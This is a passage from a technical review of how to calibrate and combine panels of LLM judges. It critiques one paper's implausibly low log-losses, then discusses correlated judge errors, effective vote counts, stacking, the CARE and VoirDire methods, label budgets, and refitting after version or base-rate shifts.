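|---|---|
| Calculated, all labels 1, vote shares of 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.022 |
| Li, JudgeBench | 0.022 |
| Li, RewardBench | 0.020 |
| Li, RewardBench 2 | 0.021 |
| Li, LLMBar | 0.023 |

The vote shares in this calculation are invented, so the exact match with JudgeBench is partly luck. But the calculation explains why the four results are nearly equal. If the results measured the judges' accuracy, they should differ widely between JudgeBench, where the majority was right on 70% of items, and RewardBench, where it was right on 90%.

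The penalty could also account for some of the full panel's lead. In the same calculation, a pooled score of 0.9 for every item gives a log-loss of 0.007, and a pooled score of 0.99 gives 0.002. The labels are the same in both cases, but the more extreme score requires a smaller departure from the identity curve. Adding judges usually makes the weighted sum of votes more extreme, so a full panel could get a lower log-loss even if the extra judges add no information.

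### Platt scaling and the 30-label threshold

Li's results for Platt scaling contradict each other. On JudgeBench, with the same weighted votes, Platt scaling has a log-loss of 0.012 in one table and 1.230 in another. The lower figure is better than beta calibration's 0.016, but the higher one is almost the same as with no calibration, even with 150 labels.

A properly fitted Platt curve can't be that bad, because the possible curves include a flat line at the base rate, which never has a log-loss above 0.693 on the calibration set. The program must have returned the scores almost unchanged. Li says that Platt scaling's two parameters underfit the small number of labels, but beta calibration fitted three parameters to the same number of labels. A simpler possible explanation is that all the calibration labels belonged to one class. Common logistic regression programs, including scikit-learn's,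 stop with an error in that case, and software that catches the error may fall back on the original scores.

Beta calibration shows a similar irregularity when labels are few. With 20 labels, its log-loss equals temperature scaling's to three decimals on all four benchmarks. With 30 labels, it falls abruptly, for example from 0.567 to 0.018 on JudgeBench. Li explains the drop by saying that 30 labels are enough to identify the three parameters. But the exact match at 20 suggests that the program used temperature scaling below some minimum number of labels.

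### Other results on the same benchmarks

Results on LLMBar also make Li's losses hard to believe. A mistaken forecast has a log-loss of at least 0.693, so an average log-loss of 0.0115 means the calibrated panel was wrong on at most 1.7% of items. Human experts agreed on 57 of 60 (95%) sampled pairs from LLMBar's adversarial set, which was designed to mislead judges. The best language-model judge in the original tests was right on 82.8% of the adversarial pairs.

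A panel can do better than its best member, but other panels have done much worse than Li's on LLMBar. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, the majority vote of five judges was wrong on 37% of the items. The paper then ranked the items by risk, using the judges' confidence and their sensitivity to prompt changes. The majority was still wrong on 24% of the lower-risk half.

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, did calibrate their panel of seven judges, using up to 300 labels. Their best simple combinations had a Brier score of 0.186 on LLMBar, where a constant forecast of 0.5 gets 0.25. A Brier score can't exceed the log-loss of the same forecasts, so Li's Brier score must be 0.0115 or lower. Li used 53 judges instead of seven, but this is unlikely to explain a sixteenfold difference.

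### Checks that would miss the problem

Li replaced the true labels with random ones and got a log-loss of 0.70 to 0.75, close to the 0.693 of a constant forecast of 0.5. Li takes this as evidence that the calibration isn't finding patterns in noise. But randomising the labels also makes the two classes about equally common, so the check can't show whether the original labels were all 1, as suspected.

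Another check found a rank correlation of 0.94 between raw and calibrated scores. Li concludes that calibration corrects the probabilities without changing the panel's decisions. But accuracy can't rise from 74% to almost 100% unless the decision changes on about a quarter of the items. Both findings would be explained if every item had the same correct label, because calibration could then move all the scores to the same side of 0.5 while keeping the items in nearly the same order.

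The most informative number Li leaves out is the log-loss of a constant forecast. If every label is 1, always forecasting 0.999 gives a log-loss of 0.001, which is lower than the calibrated full panel's on every benchmark. Li also doesn't report how many labels belong to each class.

Judging from Li's published tables, the labels appear to have been nearly all the same, but counting them could show otherwise. There seems to be no released code, corrected version or published reply so far. Zhu and colleagues cite Li's claim that full panels can do better, but don't examine the labels.

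### What survives

The theorem about additional judges doesn't depend on the experiments, so it still holds. The uncalibrated results are probably sound too. For a comparison between two answers, replacing "A is better" with "B is better" and reversing every vote doesn't change the weighted vote's accuracy or log-loss, so it doesn't matter whether the label is always the same. One exception is RewardBench 2, where the uncalibrated full panel has a log-loss of 1.454 in one table and 0.560 in another.

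The same symmetry protects temperature scaling, which always leaves 0.5 at 0.5 and so can't learn to favour one label. Its results are probably the best available guide to what calibration really achieved:

| Panel | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full panel, temperature scaling | 0.545 | 0.229 |
| Top three, uncalibrated | 0.501 | 0.200 |

Without calibration, the three most accurate judges had a lower log-loss on both benchmarks than the full panel had after temperature scaling. They also chose the right answer more often, 80.3% of the time compared with 73.9% on JudgeBench and 95.7% compared with 93.6% on RewardBench. So the results that still hold favour using only the most accurate judges, at least when the panel weights votes by accuracy alone.

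### All the judges or only the best?

But the most accurate judges don't necessarily form the best small panel. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) considered panels of five and seven judges on four datasets. In all eight cases, another panel of the same size was more accurate than the panel of top-ranked judges and was effectively worth more independent judges. The better panels differed from the top-ranked one by only two judges.

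There were 3,646 candidate panels of five within two swaps, so if the same items were used to choose and to score them, one could have scored best partly by chance. The finding is still plausible, since a slightly weaker judge that makes different mistakes can add more than a stronger one that repeats the others'. It supports Li's argument against ranking judges by accuracy alone, but it doesn't show that keeping every judge is better.

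Zhu and colleagues tested smaller panels against all seven of their judges, using a table with a separate probability for each combination of verdicts. They used held-out labels to choose the panel size. These are the mean squared errors with the most calibration labels:

| Dataset | Chosen panel | All seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| LLMBar | 0.203 | 0.211 |
| SummEval (grades for summaries) | 0.045 | 0.059 |
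| Arena100K (human preferences) | 0.233 | 0.245 |

The chosen panels averaged between two and five judges. The table uses no assumptions about how the judges' votes combine, so each added judge creates more combinations to estimate from the same labels. Simpler models, such as a weighted sum of the verdicts, had a lower error than the table in 16 of 20 comparisons. A full panel might therefore do better with a simpler model than it did here.

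The theorem supports keeping every judge when there are enough labels to learn how the judges' verdicts relate to one another, but a smaller panel can do better when labels are few and the pooling rule is fixed. The practical choice is to fit both panels and compare them on held-out labels.

### What a sound retest needs

A retest should put the right answer first in a random half of the pairs, record each verdict as a vote for A or B, and use "A is better" as the outcome. Shuffling the answers before the judges see them isn't enough, because later scoring the verdicts as correct or incorrect would undo the balance. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shuffles the answers in RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and Li also randomised the order for the added judges.

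This needs no new model runs for the benchmarks made of pairs. If the stored verdicts are recorded only as "correct" or "incorrect", someone can pick a random half of the items, change their label from 1 to 0 and reverse every vote on them. The two classes are then about equally common, and a constant forecast gets a log-loss of about 0.693. Beta calibration should do no better than temperature scaling on these symmetric data, except by chance.

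RewardBench 2 needs different treatment, because an "incorrect" verdict doesn't show which of the three wrong answers the judge preferred. One option is to have judges rate each answer separately and predict whether it is correct. With one right answer in four, a constant forecast of 25% gets a log-loss of 0.562. The 102 prompts with several right answers should be left out or analysed separately. Rating each answer separately would also be a fairer test of beta calibration's third parameter.

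Every panel should go through the same calibration methods, including temperature scaling and a fitted Platt curve. The results should include the number of labels in each class and the log-loss of a constant forecast at the base rate.

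## When judges make the same mistakes

Suppose nine judges, each right 70% of the time, all say an answer is correct. If the answer was equally likely to be correct or incorrect beforehand, adding the judges' log-odds gives a probability of 0.9995. That is right if the judges err independently. But if they are nine copies of one model, the probability should still be 0.7, as with the copied inputs to naive Bayes.

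Real panels fall somewhere in between. Adding log-odds makes the pooled score too extreme when judges' errors are correlated, meaning that one judge's mistake on an item makes another judge's mistake on the same item more likely. Agreement alone isn't a sign of this problem, since accurate judges agree because they are right.

### When shrinking the log-odds is enough

A calibration map works well if all the judges are about equally accurate and every pair shares errors to about the same degree. In that case, only the number of yes verdicts matters, not which judges gave them, and the pooled score already contains that number.

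For judges that give probabilities, there is an exact formula under simple assumptions. Let the log-odds of k judges follow normal distributions with equal variances, let every pair have correlation φ once the true answer is known, and let the base rate be 0.5. The right pooled log-odds are

(L₁ + … + L_k) / (1 + (k−1)φ)

The extremes are φ = 0, which gives the plain sum, and φ = 1, which gives the average. Dividing log-odds by a constant is temperature scaling, so beta calibration of the summed score can learn the divisor from labels without an estimate of φ.

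The same divisor is only approximate for yes-or-no votes. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Suppose also that each item has its own chance of being judged correctly, drawn from a beta distribution, and that the judges err independently once that chance is fixed. The divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6.

| Vote | Adding log-odds | Sum divided by 2.6 | Correct probability |
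|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0.986 | 0.836 | 0.845 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.927 | 0.727 | 0.674 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.700 | 0.581 | 0.555 |

The shrunken numbers are off by at most about five percentage points, while the plain sum is off by as much as 25.

This model of equal correlation closely fits panels made up of repeated runs of a single judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated error correlations between runs on LLMBar of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Because the errors are so correlated, running the same judge five times improves accuracy very little. The median error in predicting the accuracy of a majority vote was 7.8 percentage points assuming independence and 0.8 points with the correlation included.

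*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence that shrinking helps. It tested pooling methods on 39 datasets labelled by people. Dawid–Skene, which assumes independent errors, was overconfident, and temperature scaling cut its average ECE from 13.6% to 5.9%. The plain share of votes was underconfident, and temperature scaling only lowered its ECE from 12.0% to 10.6%. That may be because a unanimous vote has a share of exactly 0 or 1, which no temperature can change.

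For a panel of language models, temperature scaling lowered Dawid–Skene's ECE only from 17.1% to 12.0%. Averaging Dawid–Skene's output with the vote share before scaling lowered the ECE to 7.3%. But Singer and colleagues also give an uncorrected figure of 8.9% for a language-model panel elsewhere in the paper, so the results for human labellers are more reliable.

### Three copies and two independent judges

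Now suppose that three of the five judges are copies of one another and the other two are independent. All are right 70% of the time, and both outcomes are equally likely. If the copies vote yes and the other two vote no, adding log-odds gives a probability of 0.7. But the three copies provide only as much evidence as one judge, so the correct count is one yes against two noes, and the correct probability is 0.3. If all the votes are reversed, adding log-odds gives 0.3 and the correct probability is 0.7.

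| Copies | Other two | Share of cases | Adding log-odds | Beta calibration | Best non-decreasing map | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Both yes | 18.5% | 0.986 | 0.861 | 0.927 | 0.927 |
| Yes | Split | 21% | 0.927 | 0.749 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Yes | Both no | 10.5% | 0.700 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| No | Both yes | 10.5% | 0.300 | 0.410 | 0.500 | 0.700 |

(The two remaining patterns mirror the first two rows.)

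The correct map must send 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 0.3, so it must fall between those scores. Beta calibration, Platt scaling and isotonic regression all require a non-decreasing map, and the best such a map can do is send both scores to 0.5. Allowing a or b to be negative wouldn't help, because a beta curve can change direction only once, and the correct map rises, falls and rises again.

Calibration is still worth doing here. With unlimited labels, the log-loss is 0.671 for the raw sum, 0.528 after beta calibration, 0.499 with the best non-decreasing map and 0.482 with the correct probabilities. Beta calibration therefore removes about three quarters of the avoidable loss. It does not improve accuracy. The copies always outvote the other two judges, so the panel is right 70% of the time, the same as any single judge. Counting the copies as one vote would raise this to 78.4%.

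Fixed bins could fit the falling map in this example because each pooled score comes from only one kind of split. In a larger panel, splits that should get different probabilities can have the same pooled score, and any map from that score then gives them the same probability.

Stacking fixes this by giving each judge its own weight. A weight of 0.282 for each copy and 0.847 for each independent judge gives the correct probability for every pattern in the table. The joint regression described earlier can find such weights without labels showing which judges are copies.

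### When a weighted sum is not enough

Balasubramanian and colleagues worked out when separate weights are all that a panel needs. They used the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets and which adds a term for every pair of judges that tends to vote alike or differently. In their model, the probability of a set of votes v₁ to v_K, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, is proportional to

exp(Σ h_j·v_j + Σ W_jk·v_j·v_k)

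where the second sum runs over pairs. The h_j depend on the true answer. If the pair terms W_jk are the same for correct and incorrect answers, they cancel in the likelihood ratio. The right log-odds are then a constant plus a weighted sum of the votes, which is exactly the form that logistic regression fits. Correlation changes the constant and the weights that the regression has to find, but not the formula.

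If the pair terms differ, the products v_j·v_k remain. Suppose two judges each say yes to half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones, so neither vote alone is informative. They always agree on correct answers but agree on only half of the incorrect ones. Agreement then doubles the odds that the answer is correct, and disagreement proves that it is incorrect. A weighted sum of the two votes can't express this unless their product is added as a third feature. A nine-judge panel has 36 such products, and each requires labeled data to fit.

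To test the models, Balasubramanian and colleagues used six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and fitted everything without labels:

| Task | Majority vote | Weights assuming independence | Same pair terms for both answers | Separate pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Accuracy of a summary | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

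Most of the accuracy gain on the first two tasks came from weights that allow for shared errors, and separate terms for pairs of judges added two points. On summaries, the separate terms mattered more. These results only measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the probabilities also improved.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated the errors of good language models from different companies are. The study used nine judges from seven model families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The judges read a premise and a hypothesis, then decided whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The items came from ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people answered each question, and the correct answer was the one most people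 chose. Kohli drew 1,000 items, with equal numbers from the thirds of the collection on which people disagreed least, moderately and most.

For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one, then computed the correlation between these records for all 36 pairs of judges. The mean was 0.391. If k votes have equal variance and mean correlation φ, the variance of their average is (1 + (k−1)φ)/k times that of one vote. With n independent votes it would be 1/n times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

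n = k/(1 + (k−1)φ)

For this panel, n = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18. The same formula shows how quickly the benefit of adding similar judges runs out:

| Judges | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 18 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes at φ = 0.391 | 1 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.56 |

On two other ChaosNLI datasets the panel was worth 2.35 and 2.48 votes, and on RewardBench 1.99. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature hardly changed the result. Asking the judges to reason in writing first made it slightly worse, at 1.94. Using different companies' models was not much protection either. The two same-company pairs had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for the other pairs, and the highest correlation of all, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The nine models date from 2024 and 2025,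 so a current panel could behave differently.)

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Of the 51, 36 came from the third of items that people disagreed on most, and only five from the third they disagreed on least, so some of the errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But the judges also shared a bias toward "contradiction". The panel chose that label on 26 of the 51 items when most people didn't, although it was the right label for only 16.5% of all items.

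Shared difficulty explains only part of the correlation. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement, the mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. But three levels of human disagreement only crudely measure how difficult items are for language models, so the rest of the correlation isn't all bias.

The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. A calibration map can learn to give a unanimous verdict from this panel a probability of about 0.91 instead of 0.9995, but it cannot identify the 29 items on which the whole panel chose the same wrong label.

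### Can better weights recover the lost votes?

In a simulation where the same nine judges erred independently, their majority vote was 94% accurate. Their actual majority vote was 72.0% accurate, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, reached 71.8%. Kohli tried several ways of weighting the votes and concluded that none can make such a panel worth three independent votes.

That conclusion is too strong, because the formula for effective votes describes an average with equal weights. For the three copies and two independent judges, the mean error correlation is 0.3, so the formula gives 5/2.2 = 2.27 votes, but weighting the judges correctly gives exactly 3.

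The weighting tests are also inconclusive. One method weighted each judge by its accuracy, but the accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%, so this was almost the same as a majority vote and scored 72.2%. On the second dataset, the majority was right 77.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 84.2% of the time. Giving one judge all the weight is a weighting scheme, so much better weights than the tested ones existed there. Weights computed from the error correlations raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on another dataset from 88.7% to 86.2%. Kohli's comparison doesn't include a regression fitted to the labels, which would account for both accuracy and correlation.

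### Separating quality from shared bias without labels

Stacking needs labelled answers. Without them, a method can only use the judges' agreement, and judges can agree because they share a bias toward long or well-formatted answers.

Assuming that judges err independently sometimes does little harm. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) pooled nine small models that were answering questions rather than judging answers. Weights inferred from agreement alone, under that assumption, did about as well as weights fitted to labels. But the harm can be severe. In a comparison of 20 or fewer small judges on PKU-BETTER, a dataset of preferences between answers, Dawid–Skene was right 55.1% of the time, while a simple majority was right 70.1% of the time.

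That comparison comes from *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a method that models shared biases explicitly. CARE treats each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's quality, a few hidden factors that affect many judges, and direct links between particular judges. It inverts the covariance matrix of the scores to show how each pair of judges is related after accounting for the other judges, then splits the result into a sparse part for the direct links and a low-rank part for the hidden factors. One version assumes the strongest hidden factor is quality and weights the judges by their connection to it. Another forms three groups of judges that are roughly independent given the hidden factors, and uses three-way statistics to estimate how the groups score good and bad answers.

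On six grading tasks, the first version had the lowest mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the pooled grade and the human one. On Yelp reviews, its error was 0.69 stars, compared with 1.04 for a plain average. One version or the other was the most accurate method on five of six classification and preference tasks. The choice of version matters, though, because on one preference dataset the first was right only 54.3% of the time, while a plain average was right 63.4% of the time.

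CARE can fail because it assumes that the strongest signal the judges share is quality. If most judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, CARE will weight them by how well they measure length. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the chosen signal against a small set of human ratings when this seems likely.

### VoirDire: changing the input to expose the bias

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that the problem can't be solved from scores alone. In a simple model with one quality factor and one bias factor of equal strength, swapping the two leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so even unlimited data can't show which is which. Their method, named after the questioning of prospective jurors in court, gets the missing information from an experiment:

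1. Rewrite some inputs to change a surface feature, such as formatting or length, while keeping the quality the same.
2. Have the same judges score the original and the rewritten versions, and record the change in each judge's score.
3. For every pair of judges, average the product of their changes. These averages form a matrix G, which shows how strongly the judges react to the rewrites and which of them react together.
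4. Reduce the sensitive part of every set of scores x, replacing it with x − α·Gx/λ. Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of G, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength.
5. Choose weights for which the pooled score varies a lot between items but little between an original and its rewrite.

Suppose extra formatting raises judge A's grades by 2 points and doesn't change judge B's. With α = 1, step 4 removes A's grades. If formatting instead raises both judges' grades by 1 point, step 4 subtracts the average of the two grades from each. That removes the bias, but it also removes everything the judges agree on, including quality. The method works best when judges differ in how sensitive they are to the bias. A bias that affects all of them equally is hard to remove without losing information about quality.

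Shin and Sala tested VoirDire on 12 datasets, with 11 judges for grading and 20 for classification and preferences. All were open models with at most 14 billion parameters. These are some of the results, with the strongest of the competing methods for each dataset:

| Dataset | Measure | Plain average | Best competitor | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Mean absolute error | 1.089 | 0.694 | 0.508 |
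| HelpSteer2 | Mean absolute error | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.951 |
| Chatbot Arena | Accuracy | 55.1% | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | Accuracy | 59.6% | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| CivilComments | Accuracy | 71.5% | 74.7% | 73.9% |

VoirDire did best on 11 of the 12 and lost to CARE on CivilComments. Compared with the best competitor, it reduced error by an average of 7.4% on grading tasks and raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points on the others. In a separate test, rewrites that added decorative formatting moved its pooled grades by 0.30 points on average, compared with 0.42 for CARE and 0.51 for a plain average.

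The method still needs human labels. Shin and Sala used labels for 10% or 15% of each dataset to choose among 12 to 53 candidate types of rewrite and to set α and one other parameter. For Chatbot Arena, that is 750 labelled comparisons, which could also have been used to fit a stacking regression for the 20 judges. The main comparison of methods doesn't include such a regression, so it is unclear whether the rewrites add anything that the labels couldn't have supplied directly.

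Larger panels usually helped. Going from two judges to 20 raised VoirDire's accuracy by 5.5 to 10.1 points on all six classification and preference tasks, and going from two to 11 lowered the error on five of the six grading tasks. On the sixth, Review-5K, a set of scientific papers with reviewers' ratings, the error rose from 1.60 to 1.86. These gains are consistent with Kohli's finding, because the comparison starts from only two judges, often weak ones, and the first few added judges help the most even when errors are correlated.

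VoirDire outputs a pooled grade or preference score, not a probability, despite the word "calibration" in the paper's subtitle. Shin and Sala report errors and accuracies but no log-loss. Someone who needs a probability would still have to calibrate the pooled score.

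## How many labels a panel needs, and when to refit

The number of labelled answers a panel needs depends mostly on how many quantities have to come from them. A map on the pooled score has one to three parameters, however many judges there are. Stacking needs about one weight per judge, and a table with a separate probability for every voting pattern doubles in size with each added judge. For K judges that say yes or no:

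| Method | Quantities | With seven judges | Labels, at 50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling of the pooled score | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Beta calibration of the pooled score | 3 | 3 | 150 |
| Stacking, one weight per judge | K + 1 | 8 | 400 |
| Stacking plus products of pairs of votes | 1 + K + K(K−1)/2 | 29 | 1,450 |
| Table of all voting patterns | 2^K | 128 | 6,400 |

The last column uses the earlier rule of 50 labels per parameter. This probably overstates how many labels the table needs, because patterns that almost never occur hardly affect the average error. But seven judges have 2,187 possible patterns if they can also declare a tie, and 78,125 if they use five grades.

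The sudden improvement at 30 labels in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* doesn't show how many labels a panel needs, because it probably comes from labels that were nearly all the same.

### Seven judges on four benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues measured this trade-off with six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They divided the labels into three blocks, by default in the ratio 1:2:1. They used the first block to rank the judges, which determines which judges make up a panel of three, the second to fit each candidate method to each panel size, and the third to pick the candidate with the lowest error. The exact ratio hardly mattered, since four splits of 500 labels on LLMBar all gave Brier scores between 0.186 and 0.188.

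They compared the table with six simpler methods, which included averaging the votes, weighting them by accuracy and several kinds of stacking. Of the 16 comparisons out of 20 that the simpler methods won, 11 had a 95% interval for the difference that excluded zero. None of the four that the table won did. These are the Brier scores on LLMBar:

| Labels for fitting | Table of patterns | Simpler methods |
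|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.225 | 0.221 |
| 100 | 0.215 | 0.197 |
| 300 | 0.204 | 0.183 |

On RewardBench, by contrast, the simpler methods scored 0.022 with 50 labels and 0.023 with 800, so the extra labels gained nothing.

These budgets overstate the human work for benchmarks made of pairs, because every comparison appears twice, once in each order. The four RewardBench blocks, including the test block, contain 2,000 rows from 1,000 pairs, so 800 labels represent about 400 human judgments.

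The choice among the simpler methods also mattered on LLMBar. With 300 labels, isotonic regression on the plain average of all seven judges had a Brier score of 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 of a constant forecast. The best single judge scored 0.219, and logistic stacking scored 0.181. On RewardBench, the plain average and stacking scored almost the same, at 0.022 and 0.021.

### When a full table is worth its cost

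The table did perform best on data that Zhu and colleagues designed to require it. The label followed a parity rule involving six judges, so it depended on whether the number of yes votes was odd or even, and changing any one vote reversed it. Under such a rule, no single vote or weighted sum of votes is informative if the votes are independent and evenly split. With 16 labels, 77% of the test cases had a voting pattern that was missing from the labeled data, and the table's squared error was 0.224. With 512 labels, the labeled data included every pattern, and the error was 0.061.

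Both results follow because a method's error above the best possible is the sum of two parts. One comes from what its formula can't express, and the other from estimating its parameters. More labels shrink only the second part, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of labels.

Suppose seven judges produce all 128 voting patterns equally often, and the outcome has a variance of 0.18 once the pattern is known. With N labels, estimation error adds about 128 × 0.18/N to the table's Brier score and 8 × 0.18/N to stacking's. With 300 labels, that is 0.077 for the table and 0.005 for stacking, so the table is better only if modeling interactions between votes lowers the Brier score by more than 0.072. With 3,000 labels, the threshold is 0.007.

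Interactions between votes carried all the signal in the parity data, but modeling them made little difference on the real benchmarks. Adding products of pairs of votes to logistic stacking raised the Brier score from 0.181 to 0.183 on LLMBar and left it at 0.021 on RewardBench.

In the parity experiment, the table's lead over the simpler methods shrank from 0.123 with 256 labels to 0.010 with 2,048, even though more labels shouldn't help a weighted sum learn parity. A separate experiment used an exclusive-or rule, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The table still led there after 3,000 labels, with an error of 0.117 compared with 0.203 for the better of two stacking methods.

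With very few labels, even simple methods can do worse than always forecasting 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Weighting votes by accuracy scored 0.260 on LLMBar and 0.267 on Arena100K with 16 labels, and 0.205 and 0.240 with 64. Using the 64 labels both to choose among all the methods and to fit them gave a higher error on all four benchmarks than choosing the method in advance. With fewer than about 100 labels, it is therefore better to choose the method first and use every label to fit it.

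### Small budgets for judges that give grades

Extra labels also do little to improve a map for a single judge's grades. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 ways of turning a judge's grade from 1 to 5 into the grade a person would give, using five datasets and four judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3. Fitting on all the available labels instead of 10% of them reduced the average error by only 4.3%. Stopping at a fixed 100 or 200 labels worked better than five rules for detecting when the error had stopped falling. Stopping at 200 typically left the error 5% to 6% above the lowest error in the same run.

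The method that ranked first was streaming quantile matching, which replaces a judge's grade j with

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

F_J(j) is the share of the judge's grades that are j or lower, and F_H is the same for human grades. If 60% of the judge's grades are 4 or lower and 60% of the human grades are 3 or lower, a 4 from the judge becomes a 3. The method keeps only running counts of the grades, so it can update after every new label.

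| Method | Rank | Median error, in grades | Distance from the human distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming quantile matching | 1 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Isotonic regression | 12 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Platt scaling on the grade | 16 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| No correction | – | 0.77 | 0.36 |

This ranking is a poor guide for anyone who needs probabilities. Subasic and colleagues didn't measure log-loss or test beta calibration, and they ranked methods partly by how well they reproduce the spread of human grades. Quantile matching ignores which human grade goes with which judge grade. If a judge graded at random but used each grade as often as people do, quantile matching would leave its grades unchanged, whereas a calibrated forecast would be the average human grade every time.

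More labels didn't help on every dataset. On BiGGen Bench, where each question has its own grading rubric, no method reached the error level that most reached quickly on the other datasets. Using labels to fit a separate map for each kind of task may work better than using more labels to fit one general map.

### Estimating reliability without labels

The method in *Who can we trust?*, BT-σ, estimates one reliability number per judge from comparisons alone. It extends the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer i has a quality s_i and the log-odds that i beats j are s_i − s_j. BT-σ divides this difference by a number for each judge k:

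log-odds reported by judge k = (s_i − s_j)/σ_k

If two answers differ in quality by 2, a judge with σ = 1 should give the better one a probability of 0.88, and a judge with σ = 2 should give it 0.73. Fitting adjusts all the qualities and σ values together to match the reported probabilities as closely as possible. No set of qualities is consistent with a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so such a judge tends to get a large σ, which reduces its influence on the ranking.

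With eight open models on SummEval, the average rank correlation with human scores was 0.452 for plain averaging, 0.494 for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 0.505 for BT-σ. Most of the gain came from fitting a consistent ranking, and BT-σ's reliability numbers added a little more. Fitting a temperature for each judge to human scores gave 0.502, even though it was evaluated on those same scores.

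BT-σ can't correct overconfidence that the whole panel shares. Doubling every s and every σ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons determine only the judges' relative reliability. The absolute scale matters for a probability, though not for rank correlation. A panel that gives 0.9 when it should give 0.7 therefore still needs some labels, though temperature scaling of its pooled score may be enough.

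Like other label-free methods, BT-σ can't detect a bias that most judges share. It also needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

*DIAL* (2026) uses a small number of human comparisons to adjust the consensus of up to 21 judges. It performed well with few human labels, while a model fitted to those labels alone often had no finite solution. The adjustment helped more as the number of judge comparisons fell and the consensus became noisier.

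### What breaks a fitted map

A fitted map can become inaccurate when the judge, its prompt or the population of cases changes. Refitting is easier after a change of judge or prompt, because the old labels are still valid and the same answers only need new scores. A change in the cases usually requires new labels.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models grade the same research proposals. The changes in average grade are in standard deviations (SD):

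| New version | Average grade | Turnover in the top 30% | Turnover beyond that between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD higher | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD lower, possibly by chance | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD higher | 59% | 14 points |

The more serious changes don't show in the averages. The new Gemma was 0.80 SD stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on strong ones. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same grade, so any calibration map would give those proposals the same probability.

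Fitting a new map directly to the labels avoids having to translate the new grades into old ones to keep using the old map. For Qwen and Gemma, a straight line between old and new grades explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' grades changed. Even with a new map, the log-loss may be worse than before.

Small changes to a prompt matter too. When Zhu and colleagues asked four small judges for a single letter instead of a structured reply, 32.9% of the verdicts on LLMBar changed. With the table refitted to the new prompt, however, the Brier score was only 0.003 to 0.008 worse, so the verdicts were still about as informative.

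The cases can change while the judge stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) lists changes in user behaviour and application policies among the causes. A new model writing the answers can have the same effect, unless the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler gives this as the condition for reusing error rates.

### Correcting c for a new base rate

If only the base rate changes, the map needs no refitting. The fitted c already contains the log-odds of the calibration set's base rate, π₀. For a population with base rate π₁, that term is replaced by the new one:

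c_new = c_old + ln(π₁/(1−π₁)) − ln(π₀/(1−π₀))

Suppose the base rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The prior odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so c falls by 2.20, which divides all the calibrated odds by 9. An answer with a calibrated probability of 0.8 goes from odds of 4 to odds of 4/9, which is a probability of 0.31. The same correction works on the constant of a stacking regression or on the output of an isotonic map. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows that the best map for the new population is the best map for the old population followed by this kind of correction.

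The correction is valid under label shift, meaning that the scores of positive cases keep the same distribution, and so do the scores of negative cases. This would hold if someone had built the calibration set by randomly sampling equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Label shift leaves the AUROC unchanged, and *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) uses this as a check. A clear change in the AUROC rules out label shift, but an unchanged AUROC doesn't prove it.

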